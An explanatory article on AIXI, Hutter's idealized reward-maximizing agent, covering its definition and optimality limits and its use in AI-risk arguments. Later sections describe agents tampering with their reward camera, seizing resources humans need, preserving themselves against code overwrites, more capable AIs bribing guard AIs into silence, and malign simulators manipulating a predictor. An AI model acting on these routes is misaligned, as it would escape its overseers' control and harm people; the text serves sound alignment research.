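# AIXI as an idealized agent in reasoning about AI alignment

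## How AIXI is defined and in what sense it is optimal

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns about an unknown world and acts in it to collect as much reward as possible. Marcus Hutter published it in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and worked it out at length in the 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the agent's beliefs about the world. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people want, use it to model what a superintelligent agent would do and to show, by comparison, what a theory of real agents still has to add.

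Both uses rely on the idea that AIXI is in some sense the best possible agent. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), in *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it the "theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior". How far that description is justified depends on the details of AIXI's definition.

### Actions and percepts

At each step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward, here a number between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history.

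*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates this with a coin game. Two coins are tossed, and before they land the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins, worth a dollar together. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess 1. With biased coins, another guess may be better, and a sensible player notices this after a while and switches.

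If the agent knew the exact probabilities with which its environment responds, choosing its actions would only require calculation. Hutter treats that case first and says there is nothing new in it. AIXI replaces the known environment with a weighted mixture of all the environments a computer could simulate.

### Solomonoff's mixture

Take prediction on its own for a moment. A universal Turing machine is a machine that can run any program. Feed it coin flips in place of a program, one bit per flip, and ask how likely it is to print something that begins with a given string x. Any particular program of n bits turns up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the answer is a sum:

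$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here U is the machine, p runs over the programs (without surplus bits at the end) whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. The formula defines the Solomonoff prior, an idea Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) traces the motivation for the mixture to two old maxims: Occam's razor, which favors simple explanations, and Epicurus' advice to discard no explanation that fits the facts. In an example from Legg and Hutter, the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 fits both the rule 2k, which gives 10 next, and the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, which gives 58. The mixture includes both rules but gives 10 much more weight, because the polynomial takes more bits to write down. An object's Kolmogorov complexity, K, is the length of the shortest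 program that produces it, so a string of a trillion zeros has a very small K despite its size.

The mixture then learns from each new bit by dropping every program that printed something else. The remaining programs keep their relative weights. Suppose the data come from some computable probability distribution μ. Solomonoff proved that the expected squared gap between the mixture's predictions and the true probabilities, added up over all time, stays below about ½ ln 2 · K(μ). Because this total is finite, the gap shrinks to zero.

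Some programs print x and then stop, or run forever without printing anything more. So the probability of "x, then 0" plus the probability of "x, then 1" is less than the probability of x. Mathematicians call a probability assignment that may add up to less than 1 a semimeasure.

Hutter extends prediction to action by having the programs take the agent's actions as input and output percepts, each of which may depend only on actions already taken. The mixture never has to predict the actions, so the agent is outside the world it models. AIXI's hypothesis class, the set of environments to which it assigns nonzero probability, now contains every computable environment.

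### The AIXI equation

At step k, with the history so far fixed, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum adds up the weights of all environment programs q that output exactly the percepts e₁ to e_m when given actions a₁ to a_m. The actions and percepts before step k have already happened, so a program that does not reproduce them contributes nothing. The bracket is the total reward from the present step k to the horizon m, the last step the agent considers. Each "max" picks the best action at that point in the plan, and each sum over e averages over the possible percepts. The two alternate because the choice at step k+1 may depend on the percept at step k. The "arg max" at the front selects the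 first action of the best plan. After the agent takes that action and receives a percept, both are added to the history and the whole calculation is repeated.

Why plan to a horizon instead of grabbing the next reward? Hutter's example is a run of chess games in which the only reward comes at the end of a won game. An agent that looks one move ahead would play terribly. In 2000 Hutter thought the horizon was the only significant arbitrary choice in the theory. (Later work often drops the hard cutoff and discounts distant rewards instead.)

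*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as implicitly solving the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. The equation contains no instruction to explore, but the plans AIXI compares include those of the form "try this, then react to what happens", so it values information by exactly how much that information adds to expected reward.

### Two worlds, three bits

Suppose only two environments are consistent with the history. Their shortest programs have 10 and 13 bits, so the odds are 2³, or 8 to 1, in favor of the simpler one. In both, the action "safe" gives a reward of 0.5 per step. The action "try" leads to a reward at every step from then on of 0 in the simpler environment and 1 in the other.

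Over ten steps, "safe" is worth 5. "Try" is worth 10 with probability 1/9 and nothing with probability 8/9, so its expected value is about 1.1. AIXI therefore chooses "safe" and receives 0.5. Both programs predicted this reward, so the odds stay at 8 to 1 and AIXI makes the same choice at the next step. Because it never chooses "try", it never learns which world it is in.

AIXI doesn't try in the original version because the loss is permanent, not because it is generally reluctant to explore. If a failed "try" in the simpler world lost the agent only one step's reward and it could then go back to "safe", trying would be worth 10 with probability 1/9 and 4.5 with probability 8/9, or about 5.1 on average, and AIXI would try at once.

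Now restore the permanent loss and swap the program lengths. "Try" is worth about 8.9, and AIXI tries on the first step.

However, a program's length depends on the universal Turing machine as well as the environment, much as the length of a piece of software depends on the programming language. A translator of fixed length turns programs for one machine into programs for another, so changing the machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. In prediction, this constant adds only a bounded number of mistakes, but it can affect an agent forever. In the example, changing each program's length by three bits changed the agent's whole future. Hutter wrote in 2000 that AIXI "(slightly) depends" on the choice of machine.

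### A measure that AIXI maximizes

Legg and Hutter take intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turn that into a number:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

The sum runs over all computable environments ν. V is the total reward that the policy π can expect in ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and K(ν) is the complexity of the environment. They leave out incomputable environments because no one could test an agent in them with a computer. The weights must be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. They weight environments by simplicity because they think intelligence includes using Occam's razor well, even where it leads to a bad result. In one of their examples, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Answering "Yes" wins the note in each of the first twelve rounds but gets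 the player shot in the thirteenth. An unintelligent player who answers "No" in that round survives by luck, which the measure should not reward on average.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the formula.

AIXI is optimal in the sense that no policy has a higher Υ, provided the measure and the agent use the same class of environments, the same treatment of future reward and the same universal Turing machine. This follows because the weighted average of a policy's reward across environments equals its expected reward in the weighted mixture, and AIXI is defined as the policy that maximizes that expected reward. The result is a theorem, but it is close to a tautology because the weights in the test are the weights in AIXI's prior.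 Changing the weights can change which policy scores higher, even if the policies and environments stay the same. With the 10- and 13-bit programs, a policy of always playing safe beats a policy of always trying by 5 to 1.1, but with the lengths swapped it loses by 5 to 8.9.

### Bad priors

Jan Leike, working with Hutter, showed how bad this can get. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct what they call the dogmatic prior. Start from any mixture ξ that gives some weight to every computable environment, and pick any computable policy π, however silly. Now define one more environment, ν. As long as the agent does what π would do, ν returns percepts with exactly the probabilities that ξ gives them. At the first departure from π, ν pays 0 from then on ("hell", in their vocabulary). The new prior mixes the two:

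$$\xi'=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

with ε a small positive number. Every computable environment still has some weight, so ξ′ is as universal as ξ was.

While the agent follows π, both components predict every percept equally well, so no evidence can shift belief from one to the other. If ε = 0.01, the agent starts out 99 percent sure of ν and stays that way. Departing from π then has an expected value of at most ε/(1+ε), a little under 0.01 out of a maximum of 1. As long as the expected value of following π is above 0.01, AIXI follows it.

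Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and π gets every third bit right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior also gets a third right, which is worse than tossing a coin. Only an agent with a horizon of one step avoids this, because threats about the future do not affect it.

For an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps, another universal Turing machine gives a prior under which all policies are equally good. The machine uses the first m bits of each program as a key to scramble the agent's actions, so that, averaged over all keys, the actions have no effect on the percepts. Leike's 2016 thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, adds a third bad prior, which prevents AIXItl, a time-bounded version of AIXI, from taking any action.

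Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are unnatural, but it is harder to say what would make a machine natural. Requiring that it simulate an ordinary machine with only a few extra bits of code would not exclude the dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01, which needs just seven by Leike and Hutter's bound. Also requiring a short translation in the other direction rules out the worst cases, but only relative to a reference machine that someone must choose. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines from the way machines simulate one another, but the distribution his method required does not exist.

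The intelligence measure Υ has the same problem. For any version of Υ, an AIXI with a suitably dogmatic prior scores arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the highest possible score on some version of Υ.

That leaves Pareto optimality, which involves no weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI has this property, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has it. If a rival does better than a policy π in some environment, the two must take different actions after some history. Another environment can replay that history, then give reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. This environment only has to store a finite history and a single action, so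 it is computable and belongs to the class, and the rival does worse than π in it. Pareto optimality over all computable environments therefore does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy, including one that never moves.

### What survives of the claim

In AIXI's defense, an agent that believes the odds are 8 to 1 that pressing a button will ruin everything for good acts reasonably by leaving the button alone. The choice of machine determines the agent's starting assumptions, and unsurprisingly, some of those assumptions are disastrous.

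AIXI also keeps learning along the path it takes. Its estimate of the value of its own policy converges, with probability 1, to the true value. In the example, it expects a reward of 0.5 per step and gets it. Its beliefs about "try" may stay wrong forever, but evidence could correct them, since a history in which "try" had led to a reward of 1 would immediately eliminate the 10-bit program.

The alternatives also have drawbacks. No policy can guarantee that its value converges to the optimum in every computable environment. A weaker guarantee, that the average shortfall goes to zero, is achievable. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which adds bursts of deliberate exploration to a Bayesian agent, meets it for any choice of universal Turing machine, and AIXI does not. But BayesExp has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Worse, an agent can meet the weaker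 guarantee by falling into a trap, because once its actions no longer affect its value, every policy is optimal from then on.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real. In the two-world example, this agent would sooner or later draw the 13-bit world and press "try", with what it estimates is an 8 in 9 chance of losing everything. The dilemma disappears when mistakes can always be undone. Plain Bayesian planning converges to the best behavior if the agent's horizon keeps growing and all its hypotheses are ergodic Markov decision processes, in which it can always return to any state.

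So the reply successfully defends AIXI's rationality given its beliefs, but it does not support Hutter's arguments in 2000 that AIXI was "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". The word "unbiased" is wrong because AIXI is optimal by the standard of its own prior, which somebody has to choose. Leike and Hutter accordingly call AIXI a relative theory, though they allow that it may still serve as a gold standard.

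### Why no computer can run it

Computing the innermost sum in the AIXI equation requires knowing which programs reproduce the history. Some programs run forever without printing the next percept, and no general procedure can distinguish them from programs that will eventually print it. A computer can run all programs in parallel and add each program's weight to the total when its output matches the history. The total never decreases and approaches the true value, but no one can tell at any point how much is still missing.

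A quantity is limit-computable if some program approximates it with answers that eventually settle, though one can never tell when they have. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should meet at least this standard, because nothing beyond it is within reach of an ordinary computer, even with unlimited time, so an ideal that failed it would be useless as a guide to practical research. Solomonoff's predictions meet the standard, but Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI does not.

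Part of the reason is that actions can tie. If both programs in the example have the same length, "safe" and "try" are each worth exactly 5. The running estimates might be 4.99 and 4.98, then 4.995 and 4.997, and the action with the higher estimate can keep changing. Either action would do, but it is hard to determine that they are tied. The other reason is the infinite horizon. Hutter's original definition of value for that case conditions on percepts continuing forever, which is harder to establish than whether a program will print one more percept.

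Leike and Hutter fix both problems by letting the agent accept an action whose value is within a small ε of the best, and by defining value one step at a time instead of over whole infinite futures. The resulting agent has an infinite horizon and is limit-computable, but there is no bound on how long its answer takes to settle. Versions that finish in finite time, such as AIXItl and the sampling-based MC-AIXI, give up much more.

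## AIXI as a model of superintelligence in arguments about risk

No one will ever run AIXI, so an argument that goes from AIXI to the dangers of real machines needs something to connect the two. Writers on AI risk rely on three different claims and often run them together:

- AIXI is an upper bound on intelligence.
- AIXI predicts how powerful trained systems will behave.
- AIXI is a setting in which researchers can prove that a safety proposal works, or show that it fails.

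Any of these could be true while the others are false.

### The upper bound

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Legg, contrasts two ways of reasoning about superintelligence. One is to extrapolate from today's systems, though superintelligence may turn out quite different. The other is to reason down from a theoretical limit. The report uses AIXI as that limit and places it at the end of a scale that runs through human-level AI and superintelligence. This limit applies to our world if a Turing machine can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources. Most researchers accept this assumption, though a few, such as Roger Penrose, have questioned it.

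The bound applies to a weighted average over all computable environments. In a single environment, another agent may do better than AIXI, for instance because its designers built in the right program and it has nothing to learn. The DeepMind authors acknowledge this and allow that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for AI that has to work in ours. They see no easy fix, since restricting the environments would require strong assumptions. They also admit that the theory has done little to drive modern AI, and compare it to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a combustion engine.

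An agent could also score almost as high as AIXI on the Legg-Hutter measure and still act nothing like AIXI in our world. If the shortest program for our world has 1,000 bits, our world contributes at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to the score, so the agent could receive no reward here and its score would fall by too little to measure. Predicting what a superintelligence would do therefore takes a separate argument about its goals.

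### The delusion box

For AIXI, that argument starts from the reward, which is part of the percept. An agent that gains control of whatever produces its percepts no longer needs to do the task to get reward. Researchers call taking control in this way wireheading. According to the LessWrong encyclopedia entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would do this.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, worked the idea out for agents modeled on AIXI. Their delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its percepts before receiving them. Each action has two parts. One is sent to the environment, and the other is a small program that the box applies to the percepts the environment returns. This program initially changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with one that reports a reward of 1 at every step.

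Let P be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), because even in a world without a box the reward never exceeds 1. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that gets a reward of 0.5 per step by acting honestly will switch by the time it is two-thirds sure of the box, while one that gets 0.9 may not switch until it is 91 percent sure.

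Ring and Orseau found the same weakness in an agent that tries to predict its percepts, because it can use the box to make them monotonous and therefore easy to predict. Of the four kinds of agent they considered, only one that seeks knowledge would not use the box constantly, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it produced itself.

A reward-seeking agent that does this could still be dangerous because, unlike a human addict, it keeps its ability to reason and still sees what is going on around it. In the second half of the paper, the environment can also overwrite the agent's code. In the simplest case, the code is either intact or replaced by a "simpleton" that sets the box to report 0. The agent then receives a reward of 1 exactly as long as its code is intact, so the best policy for collecting reward is also the best policy for survival. Ring and Orseau show this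 for an agent that already knows its environment and think it reasonable to expect the same of one that has to learn. They present their results as "statements" with "arguments" because most of them fall short of formal proofs.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard addresses wireheading by defining the agent's goal over its model of the world instead of over its percepts. Such an agent gains nothing by faking its percepts. But it is no longer AIXI, and it needs an accurate model. In Hibbard's example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may get hurt without any wireheading.

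### The box that displays a number

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already discovered the delusion box. In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne examined why an agent would look for one, in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. Cohen and Hutter retell the paper's main example in an article for The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that says how good the world is. A camera films the box, and the agent receives the number as its reward. Because the box is always right, a badly chosen goal can't explain what the agent does next.

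The agent has two explanations of its past rewards. Either the reward is the number on the box (Cohen calls this the distal model), or it is the number the camera records (the proximal model). Both fit the whole history. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which rules out the distal model.

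From then on, the agent's best plan is to make sure the camera sees a 1 forever. Asteroids, cosmic rays and humans could all interfere, and the agent can always reduce the risk a little further by using more energy, including energy that people need to grow food. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says the agent would still act to cut the chance of losing reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million.

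The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out with an overwhelming bias toward the distal model.
4. Testing the two models costs it little.
5. Its actions give it some way to take control of its reward for good.
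6. It can beat less capable agents, such as humans, in any contest that it is possible to win.

AIXI meets the first two by definition. Whether it has the bias is less certain, as Cohen grants. For a program that only plays chess, "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a theory about Earth and a computer on it that scores the games. If the distal model is 30 bits shorter, AIXI initially favors that model by about a billion to one. An agent with those odds and only a few rewards to come has no reason to run the test. The lengths of the models depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, so some versions of AIXI would never hold up the sheet of paper.

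A similar doubt is whether AIXI would test the effects of tampering with its camera. People might switch it off if they caught it, and AIXI avoids experiments that risk a large permanent loss. Cohen expects a brilliant agent to find an experiment that is safe and takes few resources.

The designers could hold up the paper themselves during training and press a button that means "ignore this reward". But the agent can then adopt a slightly longer proximal model, in which the reward is what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. Cohen leaves open whether enough such measures could make the proximal model too complicated to consider.

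### Do trained systems pursue reward?

Even if these arguments are right about AIXI, they may not apply to a neural network trained with rewards. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that they mostly do not. Turner's argument concerns policy gradient methods, which make a network more likely to repeat what it did before a reward. The reward changes the network, but the network need not represent the reward or have it as a goal.

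Suppose a person presses a button whenever an AI puts trash in the can. Each press strengthens the AI's habits of noticing trash and picking it up. Later the AI works out that the button exists. Its training hasn't strengthened plans to press buttons, so it has no obvious reason to seize this one. If it has come to care about putting trash away, it has a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would gradually turn the AI into an agent that no longer bothers with trash.

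To the objection that training selects for networks that get a lot of reward, Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with reward. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced humans, who mostly want other things. Turner agrees that AIXI "will always kill you and then wirehead forever" unless its reward is something like a constant, but knows of no real training process that has AIXI as its limit.

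Cohen doubts that a system could collect far more reward than any human could unless it was trying to get reward. For example, an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 rounds of each, has to find out in the first few rounds what counts as success if it is to do well. It therefore has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it may be able to tamper with what it observes. Cohen also thinks that evolution is a poor guide to how trained agents will behave, because evolution is slow and works only with real lives. Sperm banks are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world could test an agent on imagined sperm banks before any existed.

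Cohen and Turner disagree less than they seem to. Cohen grants that "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" describe the same system. In Cohen's terms, Turner's trash collector maximizes reward with an enormous bias toward the distal model. They disagree about whether training would produce so strong a bias in a system that has to keep learning new tasks. Turner bases his argument on which computations the rewards would strengthen, while Cohen bases his on what competence requires. Neither has proved a theorem about neural networks.

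Cole Wyeth, a researcher at AIXI Labs, expects real systems to move toward Cohen's picture. In the discussion under *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth notes that today's models do not receive rewards while they work, but that AI labs want them to do tasks lasting weeks and to keep learning throughout. Such a system would have a strong incentive to track its reward. It could still have learned only a proxy, such as one that matches reward until 2027. Wyeth replies that a network that generalizes so badly about its goal should also generalize badly about everything else, and so should lose its abilities at the same time.

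That reply overlooks a difference between false beliefs and proxy goals. A false belief makes plans fail, which gives training an error to correct, but a system that pursues a proxy can have perfectly accurate beliefs and make plans that work. Wyeth does not treat the matter as settled or recommend that anyone proceed as if it were.

### Goals and signals

Wyeth was answering a reader who called AIXI "blind to inner alignment". Inner alignment is the question of whether a trained system ends up with the goal its trainers rewarded. At first sight, this question cannot arise for AIXI, because its goal is written into its equation.

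Wyeth sees an analogue of inner misalignment in AIXI. AIXI is defined to maximize reward, but it has to learn what produces the reward. An agent that has always found a star at the right edge of a game's screen may keep running right when the star moves to the left. Cohen expects a capable agent to try one direction, see what happens and correct itself. But an AIXI with a bad enough prior might never risk the other direction, and from outside it would look like an agent with the wrong goal. In a short reply, Cohen (apparently the author) adds that people first conceived of inner misalignment in the AIXI framework, and considers it an unlikely problem for highly advanced agents.

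The analogy covers only part of the problem. AIXI would give up a false belief about its reward as soon as it saw contrary evidence, but a trained system with a goal other than reward could have a fully accurate model of where its reward comes from and still pursue that other goal. Wyeth concedes that thinking in terms of AIXI leads to more work on control and less on alignment.

Another objection comes from a commenter on the launch announcement of AIXI Labs, a safety organization started in 2026. Its founders believe that reinforcement learners with long horizons "converge towards some version of AIXI" as they become more powerful, though they add that the claim needs more rigor. The commenter accepts that one can define a series of agents that converges to AIXI, but sees little reason to think that the systems companies actually train form such a series. AIXI treats reward as the quantity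 to maximize, the commenter argues, whereas developers use it to tell a system what they want. An agent that ignores what the reward signal means will end up seizing it, and is also no use to developers. They have settled on pretraining followed by reinforcement learning in limited episodes, with a fairly secure reward channel, because this conveys what they want tolerably well. The commenter would rather model advanced AI as a player in an assistance game, in which an AI helps a person whose wishes it has to infer.

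The founders do not reply directly, but Cohen and Wyeth have both criticized this alternative elsewhere. Cohen argues that an AI that infers goals from recorded human actions faces the same two models. The people may have acted to bring about good things, or to get human-like actions entered into the machine. Wyeth objects that assistance games assume a person is there, when the AI observes only a computer terminal. The commenter has a good answer: people know that everything they learn about others reaches them through their eyes and ears, and they still learn what others want. So a learner can avoid the proximal model, but how to build one that reliably does is an open problem.

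### AIXI as a testing ground

If the takeover argument is valid, a safe agent has to violate at least one of the argument's assumptions. Cohen has designed variants of AIXI to do this, because AIXI is simple enough to prove things about.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, by Cohen and colleagues (2020), describes an agent that works in episodes. In each one, a human operator sits with the machine in a sealed enclosure, reads its text and gives it rewards. The episode ends before the operator leaves, and the agent maximizes only the reward within the current episode, although it can learn from all earlier ones. If the engineers build the enclosure correctly, nothing the agent can do during an episode will gain it power outside. It might still manipulate the operator into giving undeserved rewards, which Cohen considers bad but not disastrous. The drawback is that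 the outside world gets only what the operator can understand and carry out.

Another variant, a pessimistic agent, keeps a set of plausible models of the world and judges every plan by the worst outcome any of them predicts. In the earlier example with "safe" and "try", AIXI pressed "try" when the favorable world had the shorter program. A pessimistic agent that keeps both programs in its set rates "try" at 0 and stays with "safe". When every option looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act. If the mentor presses "try" and gets a reward, the agent drops the unfavorable program, and over time it does at least as well as the mentor. How much better it can do depends on how pessimistic its designers make it. Cohen would prefer that nobody use any of these designs and that developers stick to AI that imitates people.

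Idealized agents are also useful for finding flaws in proposals. One popular idea is to have moderately superhuman AIs guard a much more capable one. Cohen argues that if all of them maximize reward, the more capable one can offer the guards maximal reward forever in return for keeping quiet, and they have no reason to refuse.

AIXI Labs plans a research program to model risks and safety measures with AIXI variants and then test the results on agents built from language models. Wyeth provisionally takes what the founders call the "modest stance" that AIXI can express what makes a superintelligence hard to align and no simpler model can. The case for this stance rests largely on traps, which are mistakes that no one can undo. Textbook reinforcement learning usually assumes there are none, but they are central to the risk from a system that people might be unable to switch off. A proof about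 an idealized variant holds for a real system only in the limit, if at all. The founders think that practical safety measures will succeed only if alignment turns out to be easy and superintelligence takes somewhat longer to arrive.

The modest stance can withstand most of the objections about trained systems, since it does not depend on any company building something like AIXI. It does depend on AIXI leaving out nothing essential, but the difference between wanting reward and wanting something else is plausibly an essential feature that AIXI leaves out.

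### The malign prior

Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that the Solomonoff prior itself may be malign, meaning that it may give weight to hypotheses in which someone is trying to manipulate whoever uses it. Cole Wyeth (2025) lays out the argument in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*.

The Solomonoff prior penalizes programs for length but not running time, so a short program can simulate an entire universe. In one such universe, which Wyeth calls Adversaria, intelligent life might evolve, spread, and become interested in other universes. One of these is Predictoria, where someone is about to use the prior to make an important decision. The inhabitants of Adversaria cannot reach Predictoria, but they can run many simulations of it that are faithful up to the decision and altered afterwards. "Run Adversaria and output what the simulated predictor sees" is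 then a program that fits all the data so far. If that program is short enough, the predictor has to take into account whatever the simulators might do next, and may start acting to please them.

Wei Dai, another participant in the debate, compared the lengths of the two programs. The program for the real Predictoria consists of the laws of physics, the starting conditions and a pointer to where the predictor's data come in. The rival program consists of the laws of physics, Adversaria's starting conditions and a pointer to a simulation. If both universes have the same laws, their total lengths could be nearly equal. There may also be a trillion simulations.

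Wyeth at first rejected the argument. Adversaria seemed to be an addition that Occam's razor removes, since its pointer also has to pick out the right planet. And if there were good reason to give a simulation serious weight in the prior, then everyone should take it seriously, and there would be no attack.

Conversations at a conference, particularly with Sam Eisenstat, changed Wyeth's mind. People know that anything that reasons about their universe is also part of it, but Solomonoff's mixture does not include this assumption. Under the mixture, the data might come from inside a star or a random cloud of dust, so the program that models our universe directly needs extra bits to specify a sensor attached to a robot or a brain. The simulators care only about decision makers, so their program needs few of these extra bits. The argument then depends on whether this saves more bits than it takes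 to describe Adversaria's physics, which Wyeth does not know.

Wyeth still has many reservations. For the argument to work, Adversaria must be simple, develop life fairly early and have enormous computing power, and its inhabitants must care about universes they will never visit. The predictor must also be able to work out what they want. The hypothesis loses weight, though slowly, each time an important decision passes without interference. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice". The blogger nostalgebraist writes in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* that the argument never made sense, while David Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks that it hardly needs Solomonoff's prior.

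One reader of Wyeth's post appealed to the bound on prediction errors, which also holds for a computable version of the mixture with limits on program length and running time. But the bound limits only the total error, not when errors occur. As another reader replied, a program with goals could predict correctly until a false prediction would best serve those goals.

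## The Cartesian boundary and the anvil problem

The malign prior argument relies on the fact that Solomonoff's mixture does not assume that the predictor is part of the universe it predicts. AIXI chooses actions as well as making predictions, and it does not assume that the agent choosing them is part of the environment either. Critics call the division between AIXI and its environment the Cartesian boundary, after René Descartes, who thought that the mind was separate from the body. Only actions and percepts cross this boundary.

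Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a function ν(e₁…e_t ‖ a₁…a_t), the probability that the environment returns the percepts e₁ to e_t if the agent takes the actions a₁ to a_t. The actions come after the bars because they are free inputs. A hypothesis predicts what would happen if the agent pressed a button, but gives no probability that the agent will press it. The AIXI equation also contains a "max" for every later step of a plan, so AIXI plans as if it will still be there at each step, choosing the best action given its full history. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI assumes its policy is fixed and that nothing in the environment can overwrite it. They compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons but is not inside the game.

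### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant, who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of safe AI, use the same comparison in *Embedded Agency* (2019). Their video-game player, Alexei, is clever enough to hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because his brain is not in the game. The other agent, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same material, and has no controller.

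AIXI is a good theory of Alexei, and Demski and Garrabrant set it up as "a bit of a foil". They want to understand Emmy as well as AIXI lets them understand Alexei, and they divide the work into four problems:

- **Decision theory:** how can an agent compare its possible actions when the action it will take is just another fact about the world?
- **Embedded world-models:** how can an agent reason well about a world too big to fit in its head, when none of the hypotheses it can hold is exactly true?
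- **Robust delegation:** how can an agent improve itself, or build a smarter successor, and be confident that the result will keep to the original goals?
- **Subsystem alignment:** how can an agent stop its own parts, such as a search process it has started, from working toward goals of their own?

The five-and-ten problem shows how much AIXI depends on the Cartesian boundary. An agent that wants money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own source code and tries to prove what each choice leads to. Suppose it proves "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". It then takes the $5. Because it does not take the $10, the second half of the statement is true, as is any if-then statement whose condition is false, so the agent has made no logical mistake. Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, guarantees that an agent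 set up to take the $5 on finding such a proof will find one if it searches long enough.

AIXI can't make this mistake, because it has no model that predicts its own actions. An agent design without the Cartesian boundary needs another way to compare actions.

### The anvil

The best-known objection to the boundary comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky. The wiki entry *Anvil Problem* quotes his prediction that AIXI and AIXItl "will at some point drop an anvil on their own heads" to see what happens. The anvil example was originally the first item in a list of objections to AIXI, where he explained that AIXI would be testing some hypothesis that predicts a reward for the experiment.

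Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, developed the argument as a dialogue with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. It has four steps:

1. In none of AIXI's hypotheses does a physical object compute AIXI's choices.
2. So in none of them would destroying an object put an end to those choices.
3. So AIXI has no built-in reason to protect the computer it runs on.
4. So AIXI will destroy that computer as soon as some hypothesis promises enough reward for trying.

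No computer can run AIXI, so the anvil argument concerns a machine that closely approximates AIXI and forms hypotheses the same way.

Xia first proposes giving the machine a scanner that reads the machine's transistors. The machine would then learn, in arbitrary detail, how its hardware works and relates to its behavior. Bensinger replies that the machine would only get better at predicting what the scanner reports. When planning, it would still assume that its future actions come from correct reasoning about an intact memory.

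Computability is another obstacle. AIXI is not computable, so no program in its hypothesis class can reproduce its choices exactly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that an environment containing a second AIXI is outside the class for the same reason. Later versions avoid this with reflective oracles, idealized devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that may consult the oracle themselves. AIXItl is computable, but it is much bigger than any of the programs it considers.

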